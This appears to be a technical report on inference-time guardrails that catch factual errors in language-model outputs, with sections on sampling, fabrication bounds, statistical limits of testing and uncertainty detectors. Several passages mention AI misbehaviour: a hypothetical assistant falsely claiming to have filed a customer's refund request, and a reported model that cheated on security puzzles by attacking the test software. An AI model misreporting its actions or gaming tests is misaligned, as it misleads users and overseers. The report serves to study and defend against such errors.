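# Inference-time guardrails: catching errors a generative model has not made before

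## What a guardrail does and what counts as a new error

An inference-time guardrail is a component that checks each output of a generative AI model while the system is in use, and passes, changes or blocks it before it takes effect. "Inference" means running a model after its training is over. An output can be an answer, a document or a request for an action, such as a payment. Developers add guardrails because language models write false statements as fluently as true ones, and because tests before release cover only a small part of what a model may later write.

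A hypothetical airline runs a customer-service assistant built on a language model and requires customers to request refunds before they travel. When a customer asks about refunds, the assistant's answer is that she can claim one within 90 days after travel. The answer is clear, polite and specific, but wrong. In a similar real case, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada in 2024 to pay damages to a customer after the airline's chatbot gave a false deadline for claiming a bereavement discount.

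### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text before the next step. A finished output is therefore one random sample from all the texts the model could have written for that input.

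Temperature is a setting that controls how adventurous the draw is. As Pozo Ramos, in *temperature*, an entry on the programming site Real Python, explains, the software divides every score by the temperature before it applies softmax. With z_i for the score of token i and T for the temperature, the probability of token i is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A low temperature shifts probability toward the top-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out. Suppose the airline's assistant has written "You can claim a refund" and the next word can only be "before", with a score of 2, or "within", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 73% and 27%. At 0.5 they are 88% and 12%, and at 2 they are 62% and 38%. So at a temperature of 1, about one in four customers who ask the same question gets "within", the wrong word. A natural way to finish that sentence is "90 days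 after travel".

Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always take the top-scoring token. That would prevent the error with the two scores above, where the right word is ahead, but it would give every customer the wrong answer whenever a wrong word is ahead. Many current models also don't allow this setting. Anthropic's interface rejects any value other than 1 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6, according to Pozo Ramos. A developer's post in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models* quotes the error message that follows a request for 0.2.

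Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee the same output twice. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers gave an open Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City", and small differences like this one led the texts to diverge further.

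This variation arises because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly changes the result, and the order depends on how many requests the server is handling together. Gond, Kamath and colleagues trace the variation to the same source in *LLM-42*. When Thinking Machines Lab fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 texts matched, though in a separate speed test the best fixed-order version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. Fixing the order makes outputs repeatable, which is useful for debugging, but it doesn't correct wrong answers.

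Repeated sampling can also turn up several different errors on one question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Read in the day-month format the prompt asked for, its three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as the real date is in autumn. A tester who stopped after one attempt would have recorded only one of these errors.

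### Errors, fabrications and grounding

Kalai and colleagues divide plausible texts into valid ones and errors. A model's error rate is the probability that a text it generates is an error. They use "error" broadly, and their examples include a misspelled greeting and a wrong count of the letters in a word. For an assistant that can act as well as write, it makes sense to count wrong actions too, such as paying a refund to the wrong account.

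A fabrication is a plausible statement presented as fact that is false or unsupported by the evidence. The usual term in the literature is "hallucination," which many researchers dislike because it suggests that the model perceives something. Fabrications have partly statistical causes, and even a well-trained model should be expected to produce some.

Whether a statement is false depends on the world, while whether it has support in the evidence depends on a particular text. A statement is grounded if that text supports it, even if the text itself is false. In *Mycelium*, a study of how researchers measure fabrication detectors, Belikova and Rykov (2026) sort statements by whether the available evidence supports them, contradicts them or leaves them undetermined. They point out that a statement can be true without having support in its source, and can be false even when its source supports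 it.

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which a news article reports that the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a model's summary says the FDA rejected it. That summary is both false and ungrounded, since the article doesn't support it. Now suppose the article had misprinted the year as 2018. A detector that only compares summaries with articles would pass a summary that repeated the wrong year, because it is grounded in the article, and flag one that gave the correct year.

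Researchers don't agree on the vocabulary for hallucinations. "Intrinsic" commonly describes a statement that contradicts the source, and "extrinsic" one that the source neither supports nor refutes, but Kalai and colleagues use "extrinsic" for statements that contradict the training data or reality. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) counts disobeying the user's instructions as a failure of faithfulness, and *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) includes logical contradictions. A published "hallucination rate" means little unless the reader knows which of these errors it includes.

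The choice also determines what a guardrail needs. Checking truth requires an outside authority on the facts, while checking grounding requires only the text the model was supposed to use. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts this contrast from Augenstein and colleagues. The airline's policy page is the authority on its refunds, so a grounded answer about refunds is true unless the page is out of date. If the customer asks whether the airport train runs on Sundays, checking the truth of the answer would require another source.

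### The path of an output through a guardrail

The model receives the customer's question, perhaps with the policy page, and generates a draft answer. A detector reads the draft and scores how likely it is to be wrong. The guardrail compares that score with a threshold set in advance. If the score is higher, the guardrail flags the draft and takes some action, such as striking out the doubtful sentence, asking the model for another sample, passing the case to a human agent, or abstaining, which means the customer gets "I don't know" or no answer. Otherwise, the draft goes out unchanged.

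If the detector scores the 90-day answer at 0.8, a guardrail with a threshold of 0.6 stops it. With a threshold of 0.9, the guardrail passes the wrong answer to the customer, which is a miss. If a correct but oddly worded answer about a rare type of ticket scores 0.7, the threshold of 0.6 flags it too, which is a false alarm. The airline can move the threshold to reduce one kind of mistake, but this increases the other. To reduce both, it needs a detector that more often scores wrong answers higher than right ones.

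*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) formally defines a guard as a computable function that takes a prompt and an output and returns 1 to block or 0 to pass. A guard is "sound" if it blocks every forbidden output and "permissive" if it passes every permitted one. A guard can trivially be sound by blocking everything, or permissive by passing everything, so a buyer can learn almost nothing from a miss rate without the false-alarm rate.

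Amer and colleagues list several kinds of detector: banned phrases, trained classifiers, a second model acting as judge and, for systems that run code or call other software, a monitor that watches each action and can stop the run. All of them work after the model has produced something. Better training data also reduces fabrications, but it does so earlier, and Lamba and colleagues class it as prevention, separate from detecting a fabrication or repairing the output that contains it.

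### Correctness and harm

This report covers guardrails for correctness. They use much of the same machinery as filters for harmful content, which is what "guardrail" often means, but they do a different job. Content filters look for things like threats or sexual content. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI systems at inference time, cites two well-known ones, Llama Guard from Meta and ShieldGemma from Google. Related tools look for malicious prompts, in which a user tries to get the model to break its rules.

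The 90-day answer shows how harm filters and correctness guardrails differ. Even a perfect harm filter will pass it, because nothing in it is rude, dangerous or illegal. An accurate recipe for a poison will likewise get past a perfect correctness guardrail. A harm filter can often judge from the text alone, since a threat is recognizable whichever company runs the chat. But the words "within 90 days after travel" don't show that the answer is wrong, so a correctness guardrail also needs the policy or some indirect sign that the model was guessing.

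Factual errors usually involve no opponent, either. People who attack harm filters rephrase their prompts until something gets through, while the airline's customer wants the truth. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) treats factual reliability and resistance to attack as separate dimensions of robustness, and a good result on one shouldn't count as evidence about the other. Both fields have false alarms. The paper describes research in which detoxification methods trained on a classifier's feedback also suppressed harmless language.

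### Three grades of unfamiliar error

An error is unfamiliar if it appeared neither in testing nor in the data that developers used to build the detector. That covers a wide range of cases, some of them much easier than others. Suppose the airline's testers have caught several wrong refund deadlines and have trained a detector on them. An error that turns up afterwards can then be new in one of three grades:

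- A new instance is another error of a known kind, in a subject and from a model that the testers covered. The assistant's answer is now 60 days after travel, or it gives the old 90 days as "three months from your flight home".
- A new setting is a known kind of error in a new subject or from a new model. The assistant gets the deadline for lost-baggage claims wrong, or the airline switches to another model whose wrong refund deadlines come in longer, more hedged sentences.
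- A new kind is an error unlike any that the testers recorded. The assistant states the refund policy correctly and adds that it has filed the customer's request, when no request ever reached the booking system.

New instances are routine because a model that samples its output will seldom repeat a long answer word for word. Even at temperature zero, a model can produce 80 different texts about Feynman. A detector that couldn't handle new instances would be nearly useless, so handling them is a minimal requirement.

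New settings are harder for detectors trained on examples. Belikova and Rykov observe that more task-specific training often improves a detector's accuracy on data like its training data while making it less portable to other models and subjects. If the airline changes its model, an unchanged detector can therefore become less accurate. A new kind of error is harder still, because the detector's training data contains no examples of it. The detector can flag the false claim about filing a request only if that claim happens to share some trait with wrong deadlines.

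The grades have no sharp borders, because an error's grade depends on how finely one sorts errors. A wrong baggage deadline could count as a familiar kind of error in a new subject or as a new kind altogether. Some benchmarks have a single label for every fabrication, while others have half a dozen or more. The grade also depends on the detector, since an error that the model's developer has known about for a year can be new to the airline.

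### A list of errors or a property of correct outputs

After the first complaint, the airline's quickest fix is to block the phrase "within 90 days after travel". This is a list of known errors. Amer and colleagues note that software can enforce a ban on a fixed set of phrasings exactly, with no misses and no false alarms relative to the list. But it can't catch errors that aren't on the list, such as "three months from your flight home" or 60 days. Somebody has to notice each new error before it can be added, probably after it has cost a customer money.

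The other approach is to write down a property that every correct output must have and check for it. For the airline, the property might be that any statement about refunds follows from the current policy page. This check can flag 90 days, 60 days and three months without anyone having seen those wrong answers before, and it extends to baggage once someone supplies the baggage policy. It can't catch the false claim to have filed a request, because the policy page doesn't cover what happened in the booking system. Catching that takes another property, for instance that any claim of a completed action must match a record in the booking system. So this approach also depends on what people thought of in advance, but one property can rule out an unlimited number of wrong outputs, while an entry on a list rules out a phrase.

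A detector trained on labelled errors falls between the two. Whether it catches errors unlike those it was trained on depends on how well it generalizes.

Checking a property is usually less exact than checking against a list. To compare "three months from your flight home" with a page of policy, some component has to judge meaning, and it will sometimes be wrong. For certain properties, no guardrail can avoid every mistake. Amer and colleagues prove that, for a model able to produce any text at all, a guard free of both misses and false alarms exists only if some algorithm can always decide whether an output breaks the rule. No such algorithm exists for the truth of statements in arithmetic, for example, and every possible guard for that property misjudges infinitely many outputs. But the proof doesn't set a minimum on how often mistakes happen in use, so a guardrail that must fail on infinitely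 many possible outputs could still be right about nearly every refund question customers ask.

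## Why testing before release cannot rule out new errors

### Where new errors come from

Developers train a language model in two main stages: pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and post-training, in which it becomes an assistant that follows instructions. Some of the training text is false, and a model can learn to repeat it. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that pretraining pushes a model toward errors even if every sentence it learns from is true.

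The proof compares two jobs, writing valid text and judging whether a text is valid. For the judging job, take a pile of texts in which half are valid texts from the training distribution and half are random picks from all plausible errors. Any language model can do the sorting. If it gives a text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the text counts as valid, and otherwise it counts as an error. Write err_iiv for the share of the pile that this method sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") and err for the model's error rate when it writes. Then

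err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts, which for many facts is tiny compared with the number of wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. For the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above the cutoff, δ is the gap between their total probability under the model and their total probability in the training distribution. If both terms are small, a model that can't tell valid texts from errors must write errors at a rate at least about twice the rate at which it misclassifies texts.

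The factor of two comes from the make-up of the pile. When the method accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, but the error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the pile, so the model writes it at least twice as often as it appears there. When the method rejects valid texts, the model has given them too little probability. A calibrated model still assigns about the right total probability to the texts below the 1/|E| cutoff. The valid texts among them can have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E|, and the rest goes to errors.

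Suppose a model has to complete a sentence about someone's birthday, and the date never appears in its training text. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If people who write such sentences always give a date, the best predictor gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the method rejects every date, including the right one, and missorts half the pile. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or 99.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

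A real training set contains some birthdays many times, some once and some never. Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate as the share of training examples whose question is answered nowhere else in the data. They prove that the error rate on facts like birthdays is at least about the singleton rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full bound also subtracts δ and two correction terms that together total about two percentage points for birthdays with 100 million training examples. A calibrated model's error rate can be as low as roughly the singleton rate, so the bound could not be much higher. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, as expected for facts that appear many times.

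The number of facts that appear only once matters, even though a model could memorize them, because it indicates how many similar facts don't appear at all. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large body of text each appear in only one obituary, many other people's birthdays must be missing.

These results assume a simplified world. Each question has one right answer, which can be written only one way and is chosen at random, so a model has no pattern from which to work it out. The training text has no errors, and users ask the same sorts of questions that it answers. Kalai and colleagues expect departures from these assumptions to cause more errors, if anything.

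Pretraining tends to satisfy the calibration condition, because if δ were large, simply rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions. Post-training can undo this calibration. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved an earlier version of the singleton result, and they point to GPT-4, which became less calibrated in post-training while fabricating less. They warn against reading their theorem as proof that fabrication is inevitable; a model that answers "I don't know" to everything never fabricates.

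Kalai and colleagues likewise consider fabrication an unintended result of how developers train and score models, not an inherent defect of the technology. Most popular benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. A developer who ranks the two by accuracy would pick o4-mini, even though it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

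Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that more training data alone can't eliminate fabrication once a model produces statements outside that data, as any useful assistant does. One of Kalai and Vempala's earlier bounds had left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate it, because the bound weakened as the data grew. Both proofs treat all statements outside the data as equally likely to be true. That seems about right for birthdays but is clearly wrong for arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule and get new sums right.

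Missing facts aren't the only source of errors. In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time instead of 1. They attributed such mistakes to models processing text as tokens instead of letters. Made-up references to books and articles don't fit the singleton result well, because most publications appear in many places. The suggested explanation is that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do.

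The airline's deadline for lost-baggage claims is about as arbitrary as a birthday. If it appeared on at most one web page in the training text, and the model doesn't have the policy page to work from, the model is likely to give a fluent guess. Nobody at the airline knows which of its rules appeared that rarely in the training text.

### Estimating what a test log has missed

Testers can still learn something about errors they haven't seen. The singleton rate applies the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. By this estimate, the probability that the next in a series of random draws will be of a new kind is roughly the share of draws so far whose kind has appeared only once.

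Suppose testers sort the 500 errors in the airline's log by kind and find that 40 of them are each the only one of their kind. The estimate is 40/500, so the next error has about an 8% chance of being a kind that nobody has recorded.

This estimate works because each record can be treated as the next error after the other 499. It would have been new if and only if it is the only example of its kind, which is true of 40 of the 500 records. If errors of kind i make up a fraction p_i of all errors, the expected share of one-off records among N is Σ p_i(1 − p_i)^(N−1), and the expected probability that the next error is new is Σ p_i(1 − p_i)^N. For a large log, the two are almost equal.

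Suppose the assistant writes a million outputs a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong. It then makes 1,000 errors a day, and about 80 of them will be of kinds missing from the log.

The 8% estimate is rough. As Kalai and Vempala note, the gap between the estimate and the truth shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of records. For 500 records, that is 4.5 percentage points, up to a constant factor. The estimate also depends on how finely the testers categorize errors. If they count wrong baggage deadlines and wrong refund deadlines as the same error, fewer errors will appear only once and the estimate will drop, even though the assistant hasn't changed. The log also has to be a fair sample of the errors that customers would encounter. If a team spends a month looking for wrong deadlines, those errors will fill the log and make the estimate misleadingly low.

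More testing helps, but often slowly. Kalai and Vempala point out that, in many natural collections, a constant fraction of the distinct items appear exactly once, however large the collection grows. If errors follow this pattern, testers will keep finding new kinds as long as they keep looking. An estimate of what testing has missed also does not show what the missing kinds are or how much harm they will do.

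### How much a clean test run can show

The best news a test can bring is no errors at all. Suppose the testers grade 10,000 answers and every one is right. If the assistant's true error rate is p and the outputs are independent, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

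Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Any higher error rate would have produced at least one error in more than 95% of such test runs.

| Clean, graded tests | Highest error rate not excluded | Errors a day at that rate and a million outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
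| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

The true error rate may be far lower than the bound, and could be zero, but the airline can't tell that from 10,000 tests without an error. To rule out a rate above one in a million, it would need about 3 million tests without an error, or about 4.7 million if one error occurred.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate how long a program is likely to keep working after it has run for a time t₀ in testing without failure. For an observer with no prior opinion about the program, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). There is therefore an even chance that it will fail within a further period as long as the test. Counting outputs instead of hours, an assistant that made no errors in 10,000 test outputs has about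 a 1% chance of producing its first million outputs after release without an error.

An observer with good reasons to trust the program before testing can be more optimistic, but that optimism then rests almost entirely on those reasons rather than on the test. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, a tester who wants even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only a thousand, must already believe before the test begins that the program can run that long.

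### Testing time and grading cost

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to confirm by testing that flight software was safe enough. They used the failure model above, in which a program receives a stream of inputs and fails on each with probability p, so the probability of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

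One reliability target for flight software is a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A program that just meets this target has a mean time to failure of about 10^10 hours, or over a million years, so a tester should expect to wait that long to see one failure. With 10,000 copies tested at once, the expected wait would still be 114 years. Running several separately written programs side by side doesn't easily solve this, because one can't assume that they fail independently.

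Butler and Finelli conceded an exception. The million-year figure applies to a flight computer that handles ten inputs a second and can't be tested faster than it runs. If a system receives one input a day but each input takes only a tenth of a second to test, about 1.3 years of testing could show that it meets the same target. For a system that receives one input a month, testing would take 16 days. Butler and Finelli set such systems aside because they usually aren't real-time. They also warned that testers must judge whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the program.

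Language models are arguably the exception. A developer can run thousands of copies in parallel, around the clock, without waiting for customers' questions. Kalai and colleagues ran four leading models through SimpleQA several times, collecting roughly 170,000 answers. The experiment cost $2,779 in total. At that price, 3 million answers would cost about $50,000. Few businesses need a failure rate as low as one in a billion. If the airline can accept one wrong answer in 10,000, it needs 30,000 tests without an error, and a computer can run that many in an afternoon.

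Language models lose the advantage when their answers have to be graded. SimpleQA comes with an answer key, so software can compare each output with the known answer, but there is no key for the questions the airline's customers ask. If a person needs five minutes to check an answer against the policy pages and the booking system, checking 3 million answers will take 250,000 hours, or about 140 years of full-time work.

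The alternative is to have another model grade the answers, as many benchmarks already do. These models also make mistakes, and Kalai and colleagues mention cases in which such graders passed long answers that were wrong. If a grader catches only half of all errors, a run of 10,000 answers with no detected errors excludes error rates above 6 in 10,000 instead of 3 in 10,000. If it also flags one correct answer in 1,000, a run of 3 million will produce about 3,000 false alarms that someone has to check.

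The problem is worse for new kinds of error than these averages suggest. If a grader only checks answers against the policy page, the airline can't learn how often the assistant falsely claims to have filed a request, no matter how many answers pass.

### When the bound applies

Besides correct grading, the rule of three requires test inputs that resemble the inputs in use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is defined only for a particular environment, and that the same operating system could be far more dependable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to predict software's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

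The airline's testers will probably write clear questions about standard tickets. Customers will paste in half an email, ask three things at once and mention a connecting flight on another airline. During a strike, thousands of them will ask about a situation that no tester considered. An error-free test is still evidence about questions like the ones the testers wrote, but the 3/n formula doesn't apply to the other questions customers ask.

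OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a model working on very hard security puzzles could cheat by attacking the surrounding test software. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that Astra's result is limited evidence about other tasks and doesn't establish that the model would respect every limit in real use.

Clean test results also stop applying if the airline's supplier updates the model or the airline rewrites its instructions, because the system is no longer the one that was tested. Repairs also change the system, and Littlewood and Strigini observe that an attempt to fix a fault can introduce a new one, with no limit on how much worse it is. The only way they see to gain confidence in a fix is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. In ordinary software an engineer can see which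 lines changed, but retraining a model on corrected refund answers may shift its answers on subjects nobody meant to change, so strictly speaking the count of clean tests should go back to zero.

Developers often fix the errors that a test set exposed and then run the same test set again. A clean second run is weak evidence that the model will not make new errors, because the fixes targeted those questions.

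Even when every fix works, further testing improves reliability more and more slowly. Testers find and remove the frequent faults first, which leaves the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military-style command and control system whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of operation.

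### Why one pass on a question isn't enough

With conventional software, a tester who has seen the right output for an input can usually stop testing that input. When each output is a fresh sample, one right output doesn't guarantee that the next will be right. At a temperature of 1, the assistant gets the refund question wrong 27% of the time, but a tester who asked it once would probably see the right word and stop there.

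Even if the question is asked five times, the assistant still has a 21% chance of passing every time. Setting (1 − p)^5 = 0.05 in the formula above shows that five passes exclude only error rates above 45% for that question. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 consecutive passes on the same question.

Some benchmarks now report results over repeated attempts. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gave correct answers on all five independent attempts for 62.5% of the questions in AA-AnalystAgent, a test on real spreadsheets and reports. Its average score per attempt must be between 62.5%, if it failed the remaining questions on every attempt, and 92.5%, if it failed each of them only once. A model near the high end would score well above 62.5% if a tester asked each question once, and it would later fail in use on questions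 it had passed.

If the airline can grade 10,000 answers, it can ask 10,000 questions once each or 100 questions 100 times each. Asking new questions is better for estimating the overall error rate, because each one adds both a new input and a new sample. Repeating questions is better for finding out whether a particular question is dangerous, which matters when one wrong answer would have serious consequences.

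### Forecasting rare outputs from small tests

Testers can learn more from a small test than the number of failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured each test question's elicitation probability, which is the probability that a sampled output for that question shows some specified behavior. They could do this even for questions that had produced no failures.

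If question i has elicitation probability p_i and the model answers each of n questions once, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

If a model has a 3 in 10,000 chance of failing on each question, it has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 questions, although no single question looks risky. In practice the probabilities are very uneven, and much of the risk often comes from the few questions most likely to cause a failure. A small test is unlikely to include the worst question that a large deployment will bring, so Jones and colleagues forecast how likely the model is to fail on it.

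They borrowed the method from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one question in n reaches. For large n, they expected and mostly found a relationship of the form

−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

where c and k are constants, which they estimated from the ten highest-scoring questions in the test. Suppose the worst question in 100 fails 0.1% of the time and the worst in 1,000 fails 1% of the time. Then −ln Q has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, a third less for a tenfold increase in n. If that continues, it will be 3.1 for the worst question in 10,000, which means a failure rate of 4.6%, and 2.0 for the worst in 100,000, which means 13%.

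When the researchers used 900 questions to predict the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about harmful answers came within a factor of ten of the truth. Over a wider range of test sizes and models, 72% did. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. Still, many developers would otherwise see no failures in 900 tests and have no forecast at all. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

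The experiments tested for harmful answers that a model should refuse to give and for undesirable choices in multiple-choice scenarios, such as seeking power. They did not test for fabrication, which would take more work. In most of the experiments on harmful answers, the researchers chose one specific output in advance and computed the probability that the model would give it, which takes a single calculation per question. They also ran a smaller version that is closer to what a test for fabrication would need, with 10,000 questions and at least 100 sampled outputs for each. Its forecasts of whether the worst question would fail more than half the time were right in 75% of cases. However, that version used a keyword search to grade the outputs, while the airline would need a million outputs checked for truth.

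Jones and colleagues also assumed that test questions and real questions come from the same distribution, and they didn't study what happens when they don't. They made no forecasts for deployments more than a thousand times larger than the test. The fit uses ten data points, so an unlucky test set can skew it.

Unfamiliar errors face a more basic limit, because someone has to specify a behavior before anyone can measure its probability. Even if a small test found no wrong refund deadlines, the airline could use this method to estimate how often they will occur among a million customers. It couldn't do the same for false claims about filed requests unless someone had already thought of that kind of error.

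### Error rates of recent models

How much this matters depends on how often current models get facts wrong, which has no single answer. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on real ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It measured how often Astra made any error in its reply and how often it repeated the error the user had reported. Only the first measure can detect new errors. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually error-prone, so the rates don't reflect ordinary use.

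Outsiders have found some of OpenAI's figures hard to interpret. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that the Astra system card doesn't always properly explain how the company ran its evaluations.

Newer models don't always make fewer errors. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it has to answer from memory, so it gives more correct answers but also more incorrect ones. *Behold Mythos!*, a 2026 article on deeplearning.ai, notes that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for factual recall on the AA-Omniscience benchmark, but only 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it could have declined. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*, Grok 4.20 had the best score for avoiding wrong answers in March 2026, at 78%. It still gave a wrong answer about one time in five when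 it didn't have the right one.

Absolute error rates are easier to find for slightly older models, and they vary widely with the test. Scores that Kalai and colleagues report for SimpleQA in February 2026 imply that Gemini 3 Pro answered 28% of questions wrong, Claude Opus 4.5 30%, GPT-5 44% and Grok 4 47%. The rate for Opus 4.5 was lower partly because it declined to answer about a third of the questions. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Opus 4.5 fabricated in about 60% of cases, or about 30% with web search, on HalluHard, a benchmark of difficult three-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and programming.

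Error rates are much lower on everyday prompts. AIgazine reports OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2 Thinking on prompts designed to mirror real ChatGPT use: 0.8% of claims were incorrect, and 5.8% of responses had at least one major error. At a million responses a day, that is 58,000 responses with a major error. A developer doesn't need the rule of three at these rates, because a few hundred tests will reveal plenty of errors.

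Error rates become harder to measure as models improve. To measure an error rate to within about 20% of its value, a tester needs roughly 100 errors, because the random variation in a count is about its square root. At an error rate of 5.8%, that takes about 1,700 graded responses. At one error in 1,000 it takes 100,000, and at one in a million, 100 million. A model that got one SimpleQA-style question in 10,000 wrong would have about a 65% chance of answering all 4,326 questions in the benchmark without an error, and a tester couldn't use the benchmark to distinguish it from a model with a tenth of its error rate.

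Testing on hard cases, as OpenAI does with its flagged conversations, partly avoids this problem. Errors are common in these cases, so a modest test can show which of two models makes fewer. But the test doesn't measure the error rate in ordinary use, and it includes only conversations in which a user noticed something wrong.

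## Signals of the model's own uncertainty

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates when researchers asked it for Adam Kalai's birthday. At least two of those dates must be wrong, which is clear even without knowing the correct one. A guardrail can detect this kind of inconsistency by asking the model the same question several times and comparing the answers, without needing a list of known errors.

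Uncertainty signals can catch errors nobody has seen before because they describe the model's state rather than the content of the error. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model gives "footballer" a high probability because its training text mentions him often. After "John Smith is a", the probability spreads over many professions, but the software still picks one. If the airline's assistant never learned the deadline for lost-baggage claims, its probability may spread over 7, 14, 21 and 30 days in the same way. A detector that measures this spread can flag the draft whichever number it contains.

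Uncertainty is only loosely linked to error, though, because a model can split its probability between two correct answers or put nearly all of it on a wrong one.

Some uncertainty signals need only the model's text, others need its token probabilities, and others need its internal calculations. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, call these three levels of access black-box, gray-box and white-box. An airline that rents a model over the internet always has black-box access, sometimes has gray-box access and almost never has white-box access.

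### Comparing repeated samples

SelfCheckGPT works with text alone. After the model answers a prompt, the detector draws 20 more samples for the same prompt at a temperature of 1. In the most accurate version, a language model judges whether each sample supports each sentence of the answer. A yes counts as 0, a no as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The sentence's score is the average, so a sentence that 15 of the 20 samples fail to support scores 0.75.

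To test SelfCheckGPT, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about individual people. They labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand and found errors in 73%. They measured precision, the share of flagged sentences that were wrong, averaged over all possible thresholds. Flagging at random gives 73%, the best method based on GPT-3's token probabilities reached 87.5%, and SelfCheckGPT reached 93.4%.

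The check takes a lot of computation. A typical passage had eight sentences, so checking it required generating 20 extra passages and making 160 comparisons. Using four extra passages instead of 20 only slightly lowered the correlation between the detector's scores and human ratings of whole passages, from 0.78 to 0.76.

### Semantic entropy step by step

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured disagreement among sampled answers as a single number for each question. Their method has to account for different texts with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", because a detector that treated them as different answers would report uncertainty where there is none.

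The method starts by sampling several answers, ten in the main experiments, at a temperature of 1, and then groups them by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other, meaning that neither can be true unless the other is. A language model judges entailment, taking the question into account because "Paris" on its own entails nothing. It has to compare a new answer with only one member of each existing group.

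The last step computes the entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. With P(c) for the probability of group c,

SE = −Σ P(c) × log₂ P(c)

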